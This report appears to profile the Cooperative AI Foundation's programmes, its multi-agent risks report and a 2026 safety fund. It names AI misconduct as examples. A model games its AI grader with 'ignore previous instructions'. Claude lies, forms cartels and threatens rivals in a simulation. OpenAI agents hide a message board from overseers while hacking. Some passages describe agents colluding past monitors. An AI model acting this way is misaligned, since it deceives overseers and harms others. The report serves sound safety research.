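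Persuasion was also the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline. This is awkward for a foundation that wants to avoid advancing dual-use capabilities, because an agent that can persuade others to strike can probably also persuade them to accept a bad deal.

The results are weak evidence about the best agents of 2026. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes failed to produce relevant text. Several entrants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the hidden ones, so they may have tuned their code too closely to the examples, as some Melting Pot teams had done.

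The contest looks more successful on CAIF's first aim, building a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models, than on its second, measurement. It drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. A doctoral student at Korea University won, and an independent entrant came second. Both came from outside the laboratories that CAIF usually funds, but neither was among the PhD fellows it chose for 2026.

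A contest meant to test cooperation can also reward harming rivals, because when only rank matters, lowering a rival's score helps as much as raising one's own. The Cooperative AI Foundation returned to this problem in July 2026 with a post called *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*.

Hammond is a co-author of both contest papers, which list the contestants separately, so he was most likely one of the organisers. Others seem to have led the work. Rakshit Trivedi of MIT and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind are the corresponding authors of the Melting Pot paper. Chandler Smith of CAIF is the first author of the Concordia paper and also wrote the foundation's account of the contest.

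The contests may have replaced the workshops that the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had said it would continue to organise at NeurIPS and other large conferences. CAIF's *Events* page lists the NeurIPS workshops of 2020 and 2021 but none afterwards, so it probably ran no more there. It did co-host a social event in 2026 at ICLR, another machine-learning conference.

### Fellowships and other routes

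The PhD fellowship is the most selective programme that CAIF runs itself. Hammond signed CAIF's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, which reported 16 fellows and 177 applications. Tilli later gave a figure of 150 applications for the same round. The higher figure is probably right, because *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reported 240 applications, an increase of 35%, which fits 177. CAIF chose 14 fellows for 2026, so its acceptance rate fell from 9% to 6%.

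Staff and outside experts judged first-round applicants on the likely impact of their research, their academic record and their interest in multi-agent problems. Fellows in the second cohort receive annual budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing, and have contact with CAIF's researchers and advisors. A few, called CAIF Scholars, can also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years. Applications for 2027 are open until 20 December 2026, according to CAIF's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* page.

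Many of the first fellows already had ties to CAIF. Going by their biographies, at least five of the 16 had a supervisor whose research CAIF had funded, such as Conitzer or Levine. Another fellow, Smith, worked for CAIF, and CAIF did not explain in the announcement how staff assessed a colleague's application. These ties matter for CAIF's own test of neglectedness, because a student in Conitzer's laboratory would probably have worked on cooperative AI without the fellowship. The second cohort looks better on this measure, with at least three of its 14 fellows supervised by researchers CAIF had funded.

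CAIF also paid for places on programmes run by others. It sponsored two trainees at MATS: Jinyeop Song, who developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has over its surroundings, and Zora Che, who studied how well models judge their own knowledge. It also supported Aron Vallinder through PIBBSS, which compares intelligent behaviour in nature and in machines. Vallinder studied how norms of cooperation spread and change among language-model agents playing economic games.

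The most ambitious partnership was a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town, which ended in April 2026. AI Safety South Africa ran it, and CAIF provided money and research oversight. CAIF pledged $100,000, at first on the condition that the organisers raise another $35,000, according to Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* page. The organisers had considered 12 to 15 fellows ideal and ended up with ten, from eight countries.

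Hammond was one of the fellowship's eight named mentors. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, about one applicant in 100 got in, which implies roughly 1,000 applications. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool that tests whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a debate. Omer Abead designed a test of whether agents correctly decide when to share private information with other agents.

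The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) developed an online curriculum for beginners in 2024. It also holds retreats for senior researchers. After the 2024 retreat in Santa Cruz, most participants said it had led to new collaborations and helped them settle their research priorities. CAIF's seminars were fortnightly in 2022 and are now monthly. The foundation lists Hammond among the speakers for a 2026 session on governing interactions between AI agents.

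### Evidence that the training worked

Tilli reported that 74% of those who attended the 2024 summer school said it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI, which is mildly encouraging.

The figure cannot show that the school changed anyone's career. People often make plans during an enjoyable week and later drop them, and they may answer favorably to be kind to their hosts. There was also no comparison group, and CAIF chose applicants partly for their motivation, so many would probably have stayed in the field anyway. That selection could also make the figure too low, since people already determined to work on cooperative AI have little motivation left to gain.

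CAIF could evaluate these programmes better at modest cost. It has had many more applicants than places, so it could compare those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected and count how many in each group work on cooperative AI two years later. The summary of the 2025 impact report by Tilli mostly describes activities and gives no figures for what attendees did next.

Several people took part in more than one programme. Formanek and Ratip Emin Berker were both fellows in the first PhD cohort. Formanek became a research manager for the Cape Town fellowship, and Berker was an assistant mentor there. Duys and Low took their work on AI representatives from Cape Town to the Toronto summer school, where they received an honourable mention. Che went from MATS to the PhD fellowship. Akash Kundu is listed as a notable contributor to Concordia and later as a Cape Town fellow.

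These cases are better evidence than the survey because they concern what people did. But they come mostly from CAIF's own announcements, where people who left the field would not appear. Several of the people also had relevant experience beforehand. Berker was already in Conitzer's laboratory when he won his fellowship. Sauerberg, a member of the winning team in Toronto, had visited that laboratory and attended MATS before winning his fellowship. CAIF seems to be good at keeping promising researchers in the field and giving them more to do. There is much less evidence that it brings in people who would otherwise have worked on something else, and the 2026 summer school, which required earlier written work, was not designed to do that.

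## From the multi-agent risks report to a $10 million fund, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, Hammond gave a short talk to AI safety researchers about a report he was still working on. He said that advanced AI agents would soon be interacting with one another, including in high-stakes settings, and that the risks would differ in kind from those of a single agent. He also said that too few people were working on these risks, although there were plenty of ways to make progress. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond (2023) also mentioned plans to propose multi-agent safety tests to Britain's new AI Safety Institute.

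The report came out fourteen months later under the same title. Its main purpose was to support the second claim, because there would be no need for a separate field to study groups of agents if safe agents always made safe groups.

### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals miss a chance for mutual gain. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

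To demonstrate miscoordination, the team trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. When an ambulance approaches from behind, the first moves right and the second left. Together they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with only 2 for a pair of ordinary GPT-3.5 models. The design almost guarantees this result, because the researchers taught the models opposite rules and gave them no chance to agree on a side. But it does show that agents can be hazards to each other even when each follows its own rules correctly.

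Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any result in a mixed-motive setting that could be better for one party without being worse for another. The loading bay example fits this definition because both firms could have earned more. GovSim, the shared-resource simulation, also fits, since even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

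The definition excludes successful extortion, even though Hammond and colleagues list extortion as a form of conflict. If B's agent gives in to extortion in the loading bay, neither firm can then gain without the other losing. Only a threat that somebody has to carry out would count as conflict, so a test for wasted gains would miss extortion when the victim gives in.

The main example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Assad and colleagues found in 2020 that profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% in all markets with more than one. Such software can collude without being told to, because a program that learns from its profits may learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. The evidence is indirect, since better forecasts of demand could also raise margins. But margins rose more in markets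 with only two sellers, which points towards collusion because tacit agreement is easiest there.

Collusion also threatens plans to use one AI system to check another. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. They expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they stem from the agents' goals, which more capable agents are better at achieving.

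### Seven risk factors

The report also describes seven mechanisms that can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent has a reason to hide what others need to know | A trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Small errors or changes spread between connected agents | News articles lost accuracy as GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote them |
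| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful traits | Cooperation failed to evolve among language-model agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in feedback loops | The 2010 "flash crash" in US share prices |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or cannot take back a threat | Automatic systems for military retaliation |
| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Several safe models together complete a harmful task |
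| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new openings for attack | A small model tricked the AI that was scoring it |

In the last example, researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on texts that said phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that another AI would score from 0 to 10. In about 4% of cases, the model used the trick and received a score of 1,000. It never used it when told that people would score the reviews.

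Hammond had listed eight factors in his talk. The report no longer treats the eighth, problems with training data, as a separate factor, and it covers traits that AI systems acquire from human data under the factor "selection pressures". It also narrows the talk's "emergent behavior" to "emergent agency".

Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete or that the factors are separate, and most of their case studies involve more than one factor. A bigger limitation is that the list does not rank the risks. They accept that most of these risks have not yet appeared, and they call for better evaluations of how likely and severe each one is. The report makes a good case that groups can fail in ways their members do not, but it is less helpful for deciding which risks to fund work on first.

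### A research agenda with 44 authors

Each failure and factor comes with suggestions for research. To reduce conflict, for example, agents could learn to reward one another for cooperating. This had worked with simple agents in simple simulated worlds, but nobody had properly transferred it to language-model agents. Market operators could also require larger minimum price steps, which one study found can obstruct collusion. Researchers had tested such remedies almost entirely in narrow economic settings.

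Newcomers can use these suggestions to decide what to try next, guidance that CAIF's 2024 open call largely lacked. But the report appeared in February 2025, a month after that year's grant deadline, too late to improve that round's applications.

Hammond led, organised and edited the report. He led the section on collusion and contributed to all the others. Foerster led the section on miscoordination, and Clifton, Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo co-led the one on conflict. The report followed discussions with the British government's AI safety task force in 2023, and some case studies came from a hackathon that CAIF held with Apart Research.

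The long list of authors supports Hammond's third claim, that the subject was neglected, less strongly than it might seem. At least seven of them had received CAIF grants, and many would benefit if funders took more interest in their field. Authors also did not have to endorse every claim. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, which soon became one of CAIF's funding partners.

### The joint fund

On 11 June 2026, CAIF and three partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. The partners were Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported them. The maximum is more than ten times what CAIF awarded through its 2024 open call.

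Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 for exploratory projects, or between $300,000 and $1 million for larger ones, over one or two years. If every grant were the maximum size, the fund could pay for about 33 exploratory projects or 10 larger ones. Companies could take part in projects but not lead them.

The call concerns agents that belong to different people or organisations, and it has four research areas:

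- Testbeds. Researchers need realistic simulations, such as virtual marketplaces, in which many leading AI agents interact over long periods. Schmidt Sciences stresses this area because it expects the others to depend on it.
- The science of agent networks. This includes how a group's abilities grow with its size and when a network of agents suddenly becomes unstable.
- Agent infrastructure. The partners want researchers to stress-test the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation or make commitments.
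- Oversight and control. This covers methods to detect collusion, trace a failure to the agents responsible and slow a group down before the harm spreads.

For infrastructure, the partners preferred improving existing protocols to creating new ones, according to the full call text in Granted AI's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026). They reasoned that developers are already becoming locked in to the early protocols, which were designed more for usefulness than for security.

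The Cooperative AI Foundation ruled out purely conceptual work, AI that mainly helps people cooperate, and solutions that need one overseer in charge of every agent. It also ruled out "toy systems", meaning work that does not involve leading AI agents in realistic conditions. That rule would probably exclude the report's driving experiment.

Some of the joint call's exclusions also differ from CAIF's 2025 grant priorities, which included AI for human cooperation as one of the eight areas and gave high priority to the tendencies of individual agents. Under the joint call, work that makes an individual agent more cooperative qualifies only if researchers also test the effect on the wider group. Work that mainly improves cooperative ability needs a clear safety purpose, which is consistent with CAIF's policy of differential progress.

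### How much the report influenced the fund

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists Hammond's report as one of three papers that inspired the call. The others are Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*, on the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised agents, and ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, on ways for agents to make secure contracts. Each paper comes from a different partner, so the partners may have chosen them partly out of courtesy to one another.

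The contents are better evidence, since hidden communication, emergent agency, identity systems for agents and emergency brakes for unstable networks all appear in both the report and the call. But the partners also cite more than a dozen earlier works, some of which cover the same topics. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) mentions the company's own 2025 framework but does not name CAIF's report.

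The report most likely helped define what the fund would pay for, but the evidence that it led to the fund's creation is much weaker. The partners did not announce who had proposed the fund or how much each would contribute. Hammond signed CAIF's announcement as Research Director, but Schmidt Sciences manages the call's operations.

Applications closed in early August, and the partners expected to announce decisions in the autumn. CAIF had announced no awards on its blog by 26 October 2026.

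### Hammond's priorities in August 2026

At the Toronto summer school, Hammond named multi-agent evaluations, the detection and prevention of collusion, and agentic inequality as promising areas of research. The first two fit the joint fund well, but the fund excludes agentic inequality as a related, distinct agenda.

Agentic inequality is the gap between people with stronger or more numerous AI agents and people with weaker ones or none. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that this gap could widen as users became able to get better performance from AI systems by paying for more computing power. In the loading bay example, if the richer firm can always buy the better agent, it will usually make the binding threat.

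Hammond also asked researchers to consider how future AI capabilities might change which problems matter, and whether their work could be dual-use or backfire by worsening the problem it was meant to solve. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic had trained its Claude model to resist exploitation by hostile agents. In a simulated business contest, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened its rivals. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training combined with training specific to business tasks, and the behaviour stopped when it removed both from a later model.

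Work on collusion carries the same danger. If developers punish agents whenever a monitor detects them colluding, the agents may learn to collude in ways the monitor misses. Researchers who build a collusion detector should be careful about letting anyone train models against it.

### Whether the field is still neglected

Hammond's first claim, that advanced agents would soon interact where the stakes are high, has held up fairly well. Anderson, a research strategist at CAIF, discusses how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests of their hacking skills. The agents used filenames in a compromised system as a secret message board to share ways to break in. Some decided to continue because others were. OpenAI once cleared the board without realizing what it was, and the agents set it up again.

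It is less clear that the group made its members behave worse. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Anderson acknowledges that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. But the board made the attack more effective, which supports the idea that groups can have dangerous abilities their members lack.

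He also recalls a hacking group that used Claude for espionage, a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had one agent divide the work into harmless-looking tasks for other agents. This closely matches a warning in the 2025 report that attackers could split a cyberattack among models that each see only an innocent step.

In both incidents, however, all the agents worked for a single organisation or group, so the incidents are poor evidence about the joint fund's subject, agents with different owners. CAIF acknowledged in June that most current cases involve teams of agents under one actor's direction. The joint fund is therefore partly a bet that problems between agents with different owners, which have only begun to appear, will grow.

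Other organisations have also started funding work in this area. ARIA has funded projects through its own programme and plans to open a testing arena for agents in early 2027, according to its *Scaling Trust* page. Australia's industry department commissioned a framework for managing agents that work across organisations, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues published in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* in August 2026. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats multi-agent risk as a separate category and cites Hammond's seven factors.

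Multi-agent risk is no longer neglected in the way it was in 2023, but testing for it still is. Anderson found almost no multi-agent tests in the system cards that AI companies publish about their models. The exceptions were some basic tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the business contest in which Claude had formed cartels. As a CAIF employee, he has an interest in finding a gap, but anyone can check his claim by reading the cards. By CAIF's own criterion of neglectedness, a good method for testing groups of agents before release would now be worth more than another general list of risks.

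### Policy work

CAIF has also tried to interest governments. The joint fund cannot pay for this work because it excludes lobbying and policy advocacy. In 2026, CAIF and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a workshop in Paris with 40 experts. The resulting memo appeared on 2 September.

Marta Bieńkiewicz, the Cooperative AI Foundation's policy and partnerships manager, summarises five proposals in the foundation's *New Memo* (2026). Agents should have standard IDs so that others can tell who is responsible for them. Developers should test how agents behave when they meet other agents. Automatic systems should monitor agents and contain problems at machine speed. Organisations should report incidents early, and governments should use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward good behaviour.

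Most of this develops the 2025 report's governance section, which Alan Chan led. The IDs look like the most useful first step, because investigators cannot assign responsibility for an agent's actions without knowing whose agent it is. But knowing the owner will not always settle who is at fault. In the loading bay, neither agent has broken a rule, so liability law would be of little use, and the firms would do better with a shared booking rule.

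The policy work appears to be mainly Bieńkiewicz's. She thanks nine outside experts for their help with the memo and does not mention Hammond. His recorded part was as one of five listed speakers at a 10 September online seminar about the proposals, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026).

### A chief executive

By spring 2026 the trustees had decided that CAIF needed new leadership. In the job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), they explained that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than they had expected, and that CAIF's activities, research priorities and even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might have to change. The new chief executive would set out a vision for the next phase, manage an executive team and find a wider range of donors.

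CAIF appointed Brigit Goebelbecker as its first CEO, and she was due to start in October. She had spent two years at the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), where she worked on strategy while the staff grew from dozens to hundreds. Her degrees are in public policy, business and related subjects, and her earlier work included a cybersecurity programme in New York worth more than $100 million. Gillian Hadfield, the chair of trustees, said Goebelbecker would work with a team that included Hammond as Research Director (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

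Hammond probably stopped leading CAIF jointly with the Managing Director when Goebelbecker was appointed chief executive, since the trustees gave her overall responsibility for strategy and results. Her experience is in building organisations, so she is likely to rely on Hammond for technical judgement. But she now has more say than he does over what CAIF does besides research and how much it spends on each activity. CAIF last published a strategy in July 2024, and its blog had no new one by 26 October 2026.
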